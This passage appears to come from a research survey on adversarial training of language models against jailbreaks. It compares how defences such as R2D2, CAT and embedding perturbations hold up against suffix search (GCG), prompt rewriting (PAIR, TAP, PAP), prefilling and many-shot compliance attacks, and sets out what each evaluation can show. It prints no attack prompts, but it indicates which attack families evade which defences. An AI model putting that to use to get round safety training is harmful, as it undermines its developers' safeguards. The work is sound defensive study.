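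*CHASE* provides some of the support for the narrow-attack explanation. Its attacker learns by reinforcement learning without templates, and a defender trained against it resisted a broader range of attacks than one trained against fixed templates. But this experiment can't settle the matter, because the learned attacker also wrote more varied prompts.

The best evidence comes from two studies that changed the prompts and the perturbations separately. To vary the prompts, the Zephyr study used PAP paraphrases and the Llama 3 study used diffusion prompts. The worst-case rates follow the same pattern in both studies.

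| Training prompts | Embedding perturbations | Worst case, Zephyr 7B | Worst case, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 100% | 100% |
| Original requests | Yes | 75% | 88% |
| Varied prompts | No | 77.5% | 88% |
| Varied prompts | Yes | 12.5% | 36% |

Either change alone leaves at least three-quarters of the behaviours vulnerable, but making both leaves far fewer. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and a trainer who fixes only one problem should expect most of the worst-case risk to remain.

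*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a result from another kind of defence that goes against both explanations. Its method selects and rescales a small number of a model's attention heads. The defence rejected an average of 97.2% of attacks when trained on GCG examples alone, 96.4% when trained on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% when trained on both together with human-written jailbreaks. Training on one kind of example can therefore protect against other kinds of attack, although these averages could hide a weakness to a particular attack.

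### The case for partial transfer

Suffix training can also reduce the success of other kinds of attack. Over HarmBench's 400 behaviours, all 16 attack methods succeeded less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr. Among the methods that do not rely on suffixes, PAIR's success rate fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. Success rates rose only within the copyright behaviours, from 9% to 12% for TAP and from 9.6% to 11.6% for PAP, and both increases are too small to mean much.

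Transfer was stronger when Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2 to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The next table gives their results with the StrongREJECT judge. The adversarial training on perturbed embeddings used no suffixes or other text attacks.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | With R2D2 | With embedding perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
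| Prefilled answer | 27.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 20.8% | 2.6% | 0% |

Applying R2D2 to Llama 2 cut PAIR's success rate by almost two-thirds, compared with less than a fifth in HarmBench. Llama 2 already had strong safety training, whereas the original R2D2 started from a base model, so the starting point may determine how far robustness to suffix attacks carries over to PAIR. The two evaluations also used different judges and behaviours, and no one has tested R2D2 on both starting points with the same set-up.

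Some of the improvement may come from ordinary refusal training, which these methods include. On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training without any perturbation lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, while the rate for PAIR, which rewrites the prompt, rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. A large drop in GCG success can therefore occur without any progress against rewriting. Adding embedding and activation perturbations lowered PAIR's rate to 3.3%, so the perturbations seem to provide some protection beyond refusal training.

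*MIXAT* reports another example, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. It broke the original Llama 3 8B on 94% of behaviours and the CAT version on none, even though CAT's training had not included such prompts. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that very different attacks suppress the same internal refusal feature, so training that protects the feature can help against several of them.

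A low GCG success rate is thus reasonable evidence that a model will also resist other token searches, and weaker evidence that it will resist fixed templates. It is very weak evidence of resistance to attacks that rewrite the request, for which measured reductions in success range from almost nothing to more than 80%.

### Which claims each test can support

A low attack success rate supports a claim only about the attacks tested and the effort put into them, although a high rate in any well-judged test is enough to show that a model has a usable weakness. Testing on attacks that training didn't use supports broader claims. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), for example, evaluates its defence on 15 attack families that it kept out of training.

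The claims in the table also assume an accurate judge, enough behaviours and a model that still answers harmless requests.

| Test with a low success rate | Claim it can support | What might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored suffixes from another model or checkpoint | These particular suffixes don't work | A new search against the final weights |
| GCG regenerated against the final weights | A standard suffix search of this length rarely works | Longer searches, other targets, rewording |
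| Several token searches with different targets, lengths and positions | Working suffixes are hard to find within the stated budget | Any attack that rewrites the request |
| One attack from a family that training did not use | Some robustness extends beyond suffixes | Attacks from other families |
| Worst case over several families | The model is more robust than others that faced the same attacks and number of attempts | An attack outside the set, as Inpainting was for MixAT |
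| Many families that training did not use | The defence generalises to unfamiliar attacks of these kinds | Attackers who adapt to the defence |
| Adaptive attacks designed around the defence | Informed attackers rarely succeed with the stated effort | A better idea or a larger budget |
| Human conversations with a time limit | Skilled people rarely succeed in the time allowed | More time, more people or specialist knowledge |
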